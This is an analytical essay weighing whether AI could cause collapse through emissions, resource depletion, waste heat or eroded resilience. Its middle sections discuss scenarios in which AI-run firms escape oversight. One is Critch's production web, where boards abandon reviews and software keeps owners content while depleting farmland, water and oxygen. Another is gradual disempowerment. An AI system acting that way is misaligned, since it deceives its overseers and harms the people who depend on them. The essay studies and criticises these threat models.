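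The most important rebound effect for emissions may occur outside data centres. The IEA warns that self-driving cars could draw people away from buses and trains, which might cancel the emissions AI saves elsewhere. Passengers who can work or sleep in a car have less reason to avoid long drives.

The effect of faster economic growth is harder to estimate. The IEA started with projections by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which AI makes the world economy 1.3 to 3.8% larger in 2035 than it would be without AI. Using its energy models for each major economy, the IEA estimated that this extra output would raise energy demand by 0.9 to 2.6%. Demand grows less than output because most of the gains go to services such as finance and software in rich countries, where people who earn more don't use much more energy.

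If the extra energy emitted as much CO2 per unit as today's, it would add about 0.3 to 0.9 billion tonnes a year to the 35 billion the world now emits from burning fuel. This estimate depends heavily on the growth forecast. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. At the same ratio of energy to output, that would add about 1.7 billion tonnes a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects 0.9 to 1.6%, which would add 0.2 to 0.4 billion tonnes.

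Growth would also help societies cope with heat, and the conflict experts whom Mach and colleagues interviewed thought poverty was a stronger cause of war than climate. The extra income could therefore reduce the risk of collapse by more than the extra warming raised it. That depends on who gets the money. The OECD projects smaller gains in Brazil and Indonesia than in the United States, and farmers in the Sahel would get the extra heat but little of the income.

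The International Monetary Fund concluded in 2025 that the cost of AI's extra emissions is small compared with its economic gains. Axios' *IMF study shows concern — but not panic — over AI's climate toll* (2025) notes that the fund valued the damage at $39 per tonne, well below what many economists would use. The fund thought AI could drive 1,500 TWh of electricity use by 2030, far above the IEA's figure for all data centres. On today's grids, that would emit about 0.65 billion tonnes and cost $25 billion a year. At five times the price, the cost would be about $125 billion, or roughly 0.1% of world output, so the fund's conclusion would still hold. But a price per tonne is based on average expected damage, and it reflects the risk of collapse only if the economists who set it included that risk.

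### The savings that AI could bring

The IEA's estimate of how much AI could cut emissions covers tools that already exist. Better control of heating and cooling can cut a building's energy use by around 10%, better driving and routing can save 5 to 10% in transport, and a better fuel mix can improve the efficiency of cement making by more than 2%. The IEA calculates that if companies everywhere adopted such tools, they would emit 1.4 billion tonnes less CO2 in 2035. That is four times the emissions of all data centres in its central case.

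The IEA's estimate assumes widespread adoption, but the agency sees no momentum toward it and warns that the effect could be marginal. Fewer than half of the world's electricity meters are digital, companies guard their data, and energy firms in one survey named a lack of digital skills as their greatest barrier. The estimate also excludes breakthroughs. AI has shortened the search for new battery materials from years to days at one American laboratory, and one candidate might need 70% less lithium. But someone still has to show that such a material lasts for thousands of charges and then build factories to make it, so these discoveries may do little to reduce emissions by 2035.

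Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, reach a much higher figure, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, measured in CO2 equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases into CO2. They studied three sectors that together cause nearly half of global emissions:

- Power accounts for 1.8 billion tonnes. AI would forecast supply and demand better and raise the output of solar and wind plants by up to 20% for the same capacity.
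- Meat and dairy account for 0.9 to 3.0 billion tonnes. AI would find proteins that make substitutes tastier and cheaper, and would nudge shoppers towards them.
- Cars account for 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes, mostly from shared trips, with a smaller part from cheaper batteries and better-placed chargers.

To estimate how many people would switch to a product, Stern and colleagues used a colour scale from dark red to dark green to rate its price, its appeal and how easy it is to get. They converted the ratings into a market share based on how earlier technologies had spread. AI's contribution is the difference between the ratings they expect with and without AI. The answer therefore depends on their judgement of how much AI will change each rating.

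The food estimate depends heavily on that judgement. Substitutes for meat and dairy would have 8 to 14% of the market in 2035 without extra help from AI and 27 to 50% in the most ambitious case. That case supplies more than half of the top figure and requires people to give up as much as half of their meat and dairy within a decade. The power estimate is also optimistic. Forecasting doesn't increase the available sunlight, so the gains must come mainly from better maintenance and from using power that grid operators now have to waste, which is well below 20% of output in most countries. At 0.45 tonnes per MWh, saving 1.8 billion tonnes would take 4,000 TWh of extra clean electricity a year, more than eight times what data centres used in 2025.

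These totals leave out rebound and AI's use in high-emission industries, so the estimate doesn't refute the Alpines' study. Cars emitted 3.2 billion tonnes in 2023. If self-driving made people travel enough to raise that by an eighth, the increase would cancel the 0.4 billion tonnes that Stern and colleagues expect shared trips to save. They acknowledge both omissions and say that interactions between sectors could make the savings larger.

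Stern and colleagues criticise two earlier estimates, one by Microsoft with PwC (1 to 2.5 billion tonnes by 2030) and one by Google with BCG (2.6 to 5.3 billion), because companies that sell AI produced them without peer review or full details of their methods. Their own figure is as high as Google's, and six of the eight authors work at Systemiq, a sustainability consultancy that releases the underlying data only on request. The IEA sells neither AI nor advice on it, and its estimate for 2035 is the lowest, at 1.4 billion tonnes. That makes it the better guide to what existing tools could do, though it is still an upper limit.

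### How large the effect would have to be

The IEA does not combine its estimates into one net figure, because they differ so much in scope and certainty. Adding the worst cases still gives a useful upper limit. The table holds each effect at its 2035 level until 2100.

| Effect | Billion tonnes a year | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres (IEA) | 0.35 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.015°C |
| Data centres (Stern and colleagues) | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.01 to 0.05°C |
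| AI in oil and gas, net of renewables (the Alpines) | 0.47 to 1.8 | 0.01 to 0.05°C |
| Faster growth (from the IEA's energy range) | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 0.03°C |
| Existing AI tools, widely adopted (IEA) | −1.4 | −0.04°C |
| Power, food and cars (Stern and colleagues) | −3.2 to −5.4 | −0.09 to −0.16°C |

The last row is rough because much of the saving from meat and dairy is methane, which breaks down within decades and so doesn't build up in the air as CO2 does. Stern and colleagues assume in their high data-centre figure that grids get no cleaner after 2022, and the IEA's later projections are much lower.

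The highest additions total 4.3 billion tonnes a year (1.6 + 1.8 + 0.9), which would cause about 0.13°C of extra warming by 2100 if AI saved no emissions. At the top of the IPCC's likely range for warming per tonne, 0.63°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the extra warming would be 0.18°C. UNEP's projection of warming by 2100 changes by about as much from one year to the next.

How much warming would noticeably change the risk of collapse is partly a matter of choice, but the conflict experts' answers give a scale. They estimated the chance that climate would substantially raise the risk of war within countries, and that chance rose by about 6.5 percentage points per degree between 2°C and 4°C of warming. An extra 0.13°C would add less than one point, much less than the differences between the experts' answers. Half a degree would add about three points, which seems a fair minimum for an effect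 that matters. Adding half a degree by 2100 would take about 17 billion tonnes of CO2 a year from 2035, or two-fifths of the world's present CO2 emissions. The worst cases for AI together reach a quarter of that.

Harvests respond more sharply to heat than wars do. If the yearly chance of losses in all four main maize exporters rises steadily between Tigchelaar's figures for 2°C and 4°C, an extra 0.13°C could add around five percentage points. That increase would matter, but it assumes every worst case at once and no emissions savings from AI. A small amount of extra warming could also push an ice sheet past its threshold if the world were already close to it, but the same emissions from any other source could do so too. AI would be responsible for under 5% of the total warming.

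AI could have a larger effect by changing how soon the world stops emitting. If countries cut their emissions along the same path but started ten years later, they would emit an extra 420 billion tonnes and add 0.19°C of warming. Starting ten years earlier would avoid the same amount. Adding half a degree would take a delay of about 26 years. AI might help delay the cuts by filling climate politics with disinformation, or bring them forward by making clean steel or fusion power cheap. None of the estimates above covers AI's effect on politics, and the IEA excludes technical breakthroughs.

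All of these figures also assume that economies grow at roughly familiar rates. The IEA mentions a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI that can do all human work brings growth of 18% a year, which would double the economy about every four years. At that rate, or at the 30% a year that some forecasters discuss, the ratios of energy to output from the past twenty years would be a poor guide to energy use, and even a carbon-free economy would release a growing amount of waste heat.

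## Whether an AI-run economy could make the Earth unlivable

Growth of 18% or 30% a year would probably require machines to do nearly all the work. Some writers think such an economy could drive humans extinct without a war or a rebellion, by using up or spoiling things that people need and machines don't. Critch's production web is the fullest account of how that might happen.

### How the production web unfolds

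*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario that begins with technology companies selling "management assistants", software that analyses a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software run their staff directly, and firms that keep people in charge fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, begin to trade mainly with one another. Together they can operate without outside supplies, and within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, on generous retirement terms.

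Few people object at this stage, because the firms sell them plenty of goods at very low prices. The firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, so regulators lose the records they would need to follow the trade. Antitrust law doesn't help, since it depends on showing that consumers are worse off. Even the firms' directors can't tell whether the firms still serve people or only keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down, so the firms no longer have to please anyone. The firms deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until people die out.

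Critch tells several versions. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with loose rules attract the firms and the rest relax their own rules to keep up. In the fastest version, trading programs strike deals with almost every major company within 150 days, give away houses and cars, and then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. All the versions end the same way because competition pushes in one direction whoever takes each step, so closing or repairing a single company wouldn't stop the process. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off.

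Real companies are under that pressure, which makes the early stages plausible. The last stage has much less support. Critch describes the depletion in a single sentence, which he repeats in each version, and gives no amounts or rates. He also says little about why the companies' owners would tolerate it.

### Why the owners would allow it

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pressed this point in the discussion that followed. Alignment means making AI systems do what their owners want. Christiano argued that if the software running a company were aligned with its shareholders, it would spend the proceeds on things they value, including staying alive. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it worked to secure electricity, and it would warn the board long before. Companies that produce endlessly for nobody's benefit must therefore be running software that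 doesn't serve its owners. In that case, the main cause of the disaster is ordinary misalignment, and competition is secondary.

Christiano also thought that owners would lose little ground to competitors by looking after themselves. In his example, the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while one owner reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If both earn the same return, it falls by about a third, since that owner's wealth grows about 6,900-fold (10,000 raised to the power 0.95/0.99). Either way, the second owner would be thousands of times richer than at the start. Keeping people alive would also take a small share of a very large economy's energy. If it used a hundred times as much as the world uses now, 1% of the total would supply everyone alive at today's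 average level.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, added that governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders of the United States, its allies and China would know about the danger. There are few enough of them to negotiate an agreement, and they have the power to enforce it.

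Critch replied that companies would give up oversight for speed. In his scenario, a board at first reviews the decisions of its automated chief executive. It then cuts the reviews back because they slow the company down, even though the software warns that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants. Every board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but none will do so alone, and antitrust law discourages them from agreeing to. He expected something similar between countries, where a faction that favours faster automation gives one country an edge, its rival follows suit, and no single step is alarming enough to prompt a treaty. He also argued that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

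That multiplication assumes that every error compounds and goes uncorrected, which is a strong assumption about companies with living owners. Christiano and Critch also disagreed partly over the word "misalignment", because Christiano counted software that keeps a board content while leading it to its death as a central example. Their substantive disagreement is about how much a company gains by dropping human checks. If the checks cost it a few percent of its income, Christiano's arithmetic applies and careful owners survive. If rivals close deals in seconds that a board takes a week to approve, Critch's account is more convincing. Nobody has measured this gain for companies run largely by AI.

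Even on Critch's assumptions, the reply explains the loss of control better than it explains the deaths. Directors who had stopped reviewing contracts would still notice that they couldn't buy food. Extinction would then require the software to ignore them or be unable to act, and either would be a much larger failure than the gradual drift he describes.

Critch (2024) later offered a different explanation in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, which is that some owners won't mind. He thinks between 1% and 10% of people will tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans, out of selfishness, short-sightedness, dislike of humanity or a belief that AI is its rightful heir, and that software that obeyed them perfectly would still lead to disaster. He expects mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight to flourish while farming, health care and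 education decline. He puts the chance of this process causing extinction through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict at 50%, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050.

This is a more direct answer to Christiano, since aligned software doesn't protect against an owner who accepts extinction. But the evidence is weak. Critch bases his estimate of attitudes on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, who are an unusual group, and saying that humanity may deserve replacement is very different from organising it. He doesn't show how he arrives at the 50%. The scenario also requires the small group to overpower the other 90% or more, who would have their own AI systems.

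### Priced out of food and land

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route that requires neither software with strange goals nor owners who welcome extinction. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to pay for labour and consumers buy about 70% of output, so companies must serve people to make most of their sales. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers need.

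Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably on investments or state payments but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop maintaining the supply chains behind goods that only humans buy. Markets also move too fast for people to take part in them or regulate them.

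Solar developers can often outbid farmers for land. A hectare of solar panels generates roughly 880 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $35,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour, while a hectare of wheat at the average world yield brings in less than $1,000. Panels cost far more to install than wheat does to sow, but solar developers in the United States still commonly offer several times the rent that a farmer would pay. This doesn't threaten the food supply today because the developers need little land. But there is a precedent for food going to whoever can pay. Ireland exported grain and livestock throughout the famine of the 1840s, while people who had lost their potatoes starved.

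Prices alone would probably not kill everyone, though. A farmer who sells to a solar company gets paid, and one who refuses can go on growing food. The first victims would be the billions of people who own nothing and live on wages, so the result could be a global catastrophe. Extinction would require landowners to lose their land too, by law or by force. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property and revoked rights before. They argue that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less and so have less reason to protect them. That also weakens Shulman's argument, which relies on governments that still work for their people.

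### How fast oxygen, water and farmland could run out

Neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate how large the Earth's resources are. EcoResilience Initiative's *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, a forum post by a conservation group, argues that resource depletion is thousands of years away. Its figures are a useful start, but most assume that resource use continues at today's rates, which an AI-run economy might exceed.

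Oxygen is the least likely of Critch's three resources to run out. The air holds about 1,200 trillion tonnes of it. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists coal, oil and gas resources worth about 640,000 exajoules, a thousand times the energy the world now uses in a year. Burning these fuels releases about 13 megajoules for each kilogram of oxygen, so burning all of them would consume 49 trillion tonnes, or 4% of the oxygen in the air. The effect on breathing would be like moving to a place about 350 metres higher. Burning that much fuel would also cause more than 20°C of warming, if the usual estimate of warming per tonne of carbon dioxide held at such high emissions, so people would die from the heat rather than from lack of oxygen.

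Killing every plant wouldn't empty the air of oxygen either. The dead plants and the carbon in soils would use up less than 1% of it as they burned or rotted. After that, only slow reactions with rocks and volcanic gases would consume oxygen, so EcoResilience Initiative claims the supply would last hundreds of thousands of years if all production stopped. Machines might benefit from air without oxygen, since oxygen corrodes metal, but rusting steel only absorbs as much oxygen as smelters removed from the ore.

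Rain renews fresh water every year, so an economy can't use it up permanently, though it can drain an aquifer or poison a river. According to EcoResilience Initiative, only 2% of the world's river basins lose more than three-quarters of their water to human use. Machines also need clean water, for making chips and often for cooling, so the premise that they could do without it is partly wrong. Anyone with electricity can fall back on seawater. Desalinating 50 litres a day for every person on Earth would take roughly 520 TWh a year, slightly more than data centres used in 2025. Replacing all irrigation water that way would take about 10,000 TWh, a third of the world's electricity. A rich economy could easily supply enough drinking water, so people would die of thirst only if it was withheld from them.

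Half of the world's soils would last 1,000 years or more at present rates of loss, EcoResilience Initiative reports, which is longer than alarming headlines suggest. Farmers can also keep thin soils productive with fertiliser and irrigation. Fertiliser needs phosphorus, and the group puts the supply at 1,000 years. That estimate can mislead because it assumes constant use. If use grew by 3% a year, the supply would last 116 years, and at 30% it would last 21. Growth that fast is unlikely because phosphorus use mainly follows the number of people to feed, although some batteries also contain it.

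Farmland is the resource a machine economy could take most easily, because it would have a use for the space. Solar farms average about 10 watts per square metre, including the gaps between panels. Solar farms supplying all the energy the world now uses, about 20 terawatts (TW), would cover 2 million square kilometres, or 1.3% of the Earth's land. Covering an area equal to all cropland would produce 150 TW, 7.5 times present energy use. Energy demand would reach that level in 68 years at 3% annual growth and in about 8 years at 30%. Companies would have good reason to use sunny deserts first, but cropland is flat and close to roads and power lines.

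The speed of Critch's fastest version isn't credible. In that version, each factory takes six hours to build and produces five more every day. If each covered one hectare, they would fill all the land on Earth in 13 days. But a solar panel takes very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it, so a solar-powered industry that put all its output into more panels could only about double each year. Starting from today's solar output of about 0.3 TW, it would take nine years to cover an area the size of the world's cropland, which is still fast compared with how long governments usually take to agree on a treaty.

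If outdoor farming failed, people might still be able to grow food indoors. The food people eat supplies about 1 TW. Growing crops under lamps turns very roughly 1% of the electricity into food energy, so growing everything indoors would take about 100 TW, five times the energy the world uses now. Today's economy couldn't supply that, but one that used 2,000 TW could do it with 5% of its energy. Survival would then again depend on whether the people or machines in charge were willing to spare that energy.

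Critch also lists pollution, which could make land unusable well before machines covered it. Nobody has estimated this for an AI-run economy, but a calculation is possible for sulphur hexafluoride, a gas that insulates high-voltage equipment. It traps more heat per tonne than any other greenhouse gas in industrial use, and an expanding power grid would leak more of it. Matching the warming effect of doubled CO2 would take around 170 million tonnes. Leaks are now roughly 9,000 tonnes a year, so a grid a hundred times larger with equally leaky equipment would take about two centuries to release that much. Reaching that level quickly would require deliberate production, as in the scenario that RAND's team could not rule out.

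### Explosive growth and efficiency

Most of these timescales depend on the growth rate. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developed in an economy organised around growth is unlikely to serve human or environmental goals. They write that explosive growth from AI could be catastrophic for the environment because, due to the rebound effect, any gains in efficiency would probably be "dwarfed by the sheer scale of economic activity".

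O'Neill and colleagues don't calculate this, but the arithmetic supports their claim if the growth happens. At 30% growth a year, output would rise 190-fold in twenty years. To keep energy use level, the energy used per unit of output would have to fall by more than 99%. If efficiency improved by 2% a year, roughly its best pace in recent decades, energy use would rise about 127-fold. With 3% growth and the same efficiency gains, it would rise by only a fifth.

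The contested part is whether growth will be explosive. O'Neill and colleagues chart forecasts that range from a few percent of extra output over a decade to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster. They plausibly attribute this range to different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. AI researchers tend to expect artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost any intellectual task, while most economists don't, and the low estimates consider only models of roughly GPT-4's ability. Fast growth would need mines, factories and power stations as well as clever software. During China's industrial boom of the early 2000s, the largest in history, its electricity use grew by about 15% a year.

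O'Neill and colleagues' proposed remedies include caps on total resource use. A cap would stop rebound, because companies could spend their savings on more output only within the limit. Governments would have to be able to measure what companies use and punish those that cheat. They lose that ability in the production web, so the caps would have to exist before that stage. Their claim that building general AI in a growth-driven economy would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth is less convincing. A company can pursue growth without its software having that goal, and Christiano's question about where such a goal would come from applies here too.

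### The heat that energy use releases

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, even when it comes from carbon-free sources. This waste heat is separate from the greenhouse effect and is small at present. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres, the 20 TW people now use comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 3.10 watts per square metre from all human influence on the climate since 1750.

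A hundredfold rise in energy use would bring waste heat to about 3.9 watts per square metre, the same heating as a doubling of CO2, and would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. Energy use would reach that level in 156 years if it grew by 3% a year, or in 18 years if it grew by 30% a year.

| Energy use compared with today | Eventual effect | At 2% a year | At 3% | At 15% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
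| 100 times (2,000 TW) | About 3°C | 233 years | 156 years | 33 years | 18 years |
| 230 times (4,600 TW) | About 7°C, deadly heat in some regions | 275 years | 184 years | 39 years | 21 years |
| 400 times (8,000 TW) | About 12°C, deadly heat where most people live | 303 years | 203 years | 43 years | 23 years |
| 1,300 times (26,000 TW) | Possible runaway greenhouse | 362 years | 243 years | 51 years | 27 years |

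CO2 probably can't cause a full runaway, but waste heat could (last row), because it adds to the heat that the planet has to shed, as a brighter sun would. Goldblatt and Watson's figures leave a margin of 51 to 71 watts per square metre. People could in principle close it by using 1,300 to 1,800 times as much energy as they do now, but everyone outside a cooled shelter would have died long before that.

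The warming would lag behind the energy use, since oceans take decades to centuries to heat up. At 30% growth, energy use would go from the first threshold in the table to the last in less than ten years, and much of the warming would come afterwards.

Published estimates agree on the overall pattern but differ on how much energy use would cause a given amount of warming. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) estimates that 7°C of warming would take 12,000 TW and 12°C would take 22,000 TW. These figures are more than twice those in the table because the calculation holds the Earth's reflectivity and its ability to radiate heat constant, which leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour. The paper projects 12°C of warming by 2370 if energy use grows 2% a year, and by about 2120 if it grows 7%.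 The disagreement changes the dates little, since at 30% annual growth a threshold nearly three times higher is reached only about four years later.

Nachtrieb and Smith set their limit at the boiling point of water, which their formula puts about 310 years away at 3% growth and 62 years away at 15%. Boiling is the wrong threshold for a question about survival, and the formula ignores feedbacks, so it gives a later date than the runaway threshold does. Their analysis of fuel is more useful. The heavy hydrogen in the oceans, which fusion reactors could burn, holds enough energy for 25 billion years at today's rate of use, but only about 680 years at 3% growth. An economy that ran on fusion would therefore reach the heat limit before it ran out of fuel.

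Nachtrieb and Smith take their 15% growth rate from the recent growth in data-centre electricity use, so it can't apply to the whole economy yet. They also count all data centres as AI. They expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by around 2050, but their growth rates of 15% for AI and 2.9% for everything else put the crossing closer to 2059. If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 15% a year from its 2024 level of 416 TWh, they would take about 76 years to release as much heat as a doubling of CO2 would trap, and no industry has ever grown that fast for that long.

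If an economy still ran mostly on fossil fuels, its CO2 emissions would overheat the Earth before its waste heat did. If emissions grew by 3% a year from today's level, they would add another 3°C of warming in about 59 years, or in about 14 years if they grew by 30% a year. Waste heat is therefore a limit on a clean, very large economy, especially one powered by nuclear fission or fusion.

### Solar power and lighter growth

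Solar power weakens the waste-heat argument, because sunlight that hits the ground turns into heat whether or not a panel catches it first. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore calls solar and wind power for computing "thermodynamically safe". But *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses simple theoretical models to estimate that a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by about 1% a year. The estimate applies whether the energy comes from the planet's star or from fuels in the ground.

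The heat that solar panels add depends partly on where they are. Bright desert sand reflects around 35% of sunlight and a dark panel about 10%, so a panel on sand absorbs an extra 25 units of every 100 that arrive. It turns about 20 of the 100 into electricity. Each unit of electricity therefore adds about 1.25 units of heat to the planet, compared with about 3 for a nuclear power station. Over dark ocean, the added heat would be close to zero. Panels in space that beamed power down would add heat, because the sunlight they collected would otherwise have missed the Earth.

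Area is the other limit. At 10 watts per square metre, 2,000 TW of solar power would need 200 million square kilometres, a third more than all the land on Earth. Better panels and floating solar farms would raise the limit, but not by enough for many more doublings of power use. Solar power largely avoids the heat problem but makes competition for land much worse, which may be the more serious problem for people because they need land to grow food.

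Energy use also doesn't have to grow as fast as the economy. World energy use has grown by about 2.1% a year since 1964, more slowly than output, and much of what rich people buy is services. If output grew by 30% a year but energy use by only 15%, energy use would take 33 years to grow a hundredfold instead of 18. In a machine economy, much of the growth would be in computing, which could become far more energy-efficient. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information, and today's chips use about 100,000 times that much. In principle, computing could therefore grow 100,000-fold without producing more heat, which would take 44 years at 30% a year. Practical chips will probably never get near the limit, and factories, mines and robots have much less room to improve, so using less energy per unit of output would delay the heat problem but not prevent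 it.

Both escapes make 18 years a poor forecast. That figure depends on three conditions: energy use itself grows by 30% a year, the energy comes mostly from nuclear power, and nobody stops the growth as the planet heats up. The third condition is the weakest, because hot air also makes machines harder to cool, so the companies would have their own reasons to slow down or move their computing into space.

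### A 6.5-year countdown

The most alarming claim about AI's heat comes from *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, in which Zhu and Zhu (2026) warn that without radical change the Earth will cross a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years. They assume that the planet is 0.3°C short of 1.5°C of warming. At a heat capacity of 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree, warming it by that much would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently takes in 1.36 watts per square metre more than it sends back to space, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, so it would gain that much heat in about 6.5 years.

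This date for passing 1.5°C is close to the estimate by Forster and colleagues of around 2030, but partly by luck. The heat capacity that Zhu and Zhu use implies warming of 0.46°C per decade, faster than the measured human-induced rate of 0.27°C, which makes the countdown too short. They also start from about 1.2°C of warming, below the human-induced figure of 1.37°C for 2025, which makes it too long.

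Zhu and Zhu describe passing 1.5°C as an irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem, which is wrong, or at least unsupported. Several tipping points do lie near that temperature, but ice sheets take centuries to millennia to melt, and by WMO's figures 2024 averaged more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels without any such collapse.

AI enters the calculation only in the paper's "accelerationist" scenario, where heat from computing shortens the countdown to four or five years. The paper gives no figure for that heat, but its other numbers imply one. Using up the buffer in five years would take 2.84 × 10²² joules a year, which is 6.5 × 10²¹ more than the planet gains now. That is about 206 TW of extra heat, ten times humanity's total energy use. A four-year countdown would need about 430 TW, more than twenty times that use.

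Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 0.055 TW. To release enough heat for a five-year countdown, their electricity use would have to grow more than eightfold every year for five years. It grew by 17% in 2025, and by 50% at centres that specialise in AI. A second set of data centres as large as today's would shorten the 6.5 years by about four and a half hours. Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat a minor factor for now, which is hard to reconcile with a scenario that brings the deadline forward by a quarter or more.

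Their underlying mistake is to treat the planet's energy imbalance as waste heat that hasn't escaped. The imbalance is about 690 TW, and nearly all of it is sunlight trapped by greenhouse gases. People release 20 TW of heat, which is 3% of the imbalance. Their first paper also distinguished solar power, which it called safe, from fossil and nuclear power, which add new heat, but their second paper drops this distinction.

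The same mistake undermines the proposed remedy. In the first paper, Zhu and Zhu propose judging AI by how much heat it saves elsewhere, for example by planning better routes for the more than 40,000 large ships at sea. They suggest that AI could cool the planet if each joule of computing removed ten joules of waste. In Part II they add that AI must also help reduce the greenhouse effect, but nearly all the benefit would have to come from that reduction. Eliminating all the heat that people release would extend Zhu and Zhu's countdown by about ten weeks. The ships matter because their fuel emits CO2, which traps heat for centuries.

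## Models in which AI weakens society until a shock breaks it

In the third mechanism, AI damages the institutions that people depend on in an emergency, and a drought that those institutions would once have managed then makes them collapse. Climate change could cause the drought even if every data centre ran on clean power, so the mechanism doesn't depend on the heat and CO2 that AI adds, which on present trends are too small to threaten human survival. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Adam Bales of the University of Oxford have set out models of this general kind, though neither makes the shock a climatic one.

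### How small failures build up

Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a single superintelligent system acts across finance, factories and power grids at once and causes the disaster by itself. On the accumulative route, many ordinary AI systems each do limited damage. Together they wear down "systemic resilience", a society's ability to absorb a shock and return to normal, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

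Kasirzadeh takes the steps between a small fault and a collapse from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. The first step is perturbation, a local fault such as a bug in one AI model. During propagation, the fault spreads along connections, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. During amplification, the effects grow as they spread, either because other systems build on the faulty output or because the effects loop back to their source and start again, larger each time. In the final step, transition, the system passes a threshold and changes abruptly into a different state. She compares this to a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

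A hypothetical food crisis shows how the stages fit together. An AI forecast wrongly predicts a poor wheat harvest. Trading programs that rely on the forecast buy grain, which raises the price. Governments take the high price as a sign of shortage and ban exports, which raises the price further. Eventually importing countries can't buy wheat at any price, even though the harvest was normal.

Kasirzadeh also thinks that society becomes less able to correct itself as the harms accumulate. Each disruption uses up some of its capacity to repair the next, so a fault that would do little damage today could be disastrous ten years later.

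She applies the stages to the economy, politics and the military, explaining that a full map of the global system isn't feasible. This leaves out farming, water and the climate, so a failed harvest could enter the model only as one of the "external events" that may put further stress on a weakened society.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, uses her term more narrowly, for risk that develops through repeated everyday exchanges between users and AI systems. The paper contrasts accumulative risks with existential ones, whereas Kasirzadeh argues that accumulative risks can lead to existential ones.

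### The collapse of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Rival blocs centered on the United States and China run separate financial systems. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

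Then an AI-driven cyberattack strikes power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in healthcare and communications malfunction as conditions become more volatile. Governments are too absorbed in crises at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh doesn't offer these figures as forecasts. The size of the trigger is a greater problem. She holds that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but a simultaneous blackout on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. The story therefore can't show how much the earlier damage mattered, which would require comparing the effects of the same blackout on societies with and without the accumulated harms.

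The scenario leaves out climate change and the energy used to train AI, although Kasirzadeh counts that energy use among AI's social risks. Leaving out AI's emissions is reasonable because they add so little heat, but that reason doesn't apply to the warming from everything else, which would reach about 1.8°C by 2040 at the present rate.

She anticipates the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its chance of recovery. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but the world economy was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic, so it is not evidence of a collapse without recovery.

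### Bales's polycrisis model

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) sets out a related argument in more explicit steps. A threat model is a systematic account of one way AI might lead to catastrophe, by which Bales means an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. He compares his model to NASA's studies of how a space mission could go wrong, which don't claim that it will.

Bales begins with three assumptions about the coming decades. Power stays spread among many governments, companies and other human institutions, so none can ignore the united opposition of the rest. Change speeds up, but people can still follow it, at least with AI tools. AI agents multiply without becoming insatiable, so none conquers the world for some trivial goal. Bales doesn't defend these assumptions, and he allows that later events could overturn them. They describe change slow enough for warming to matter.

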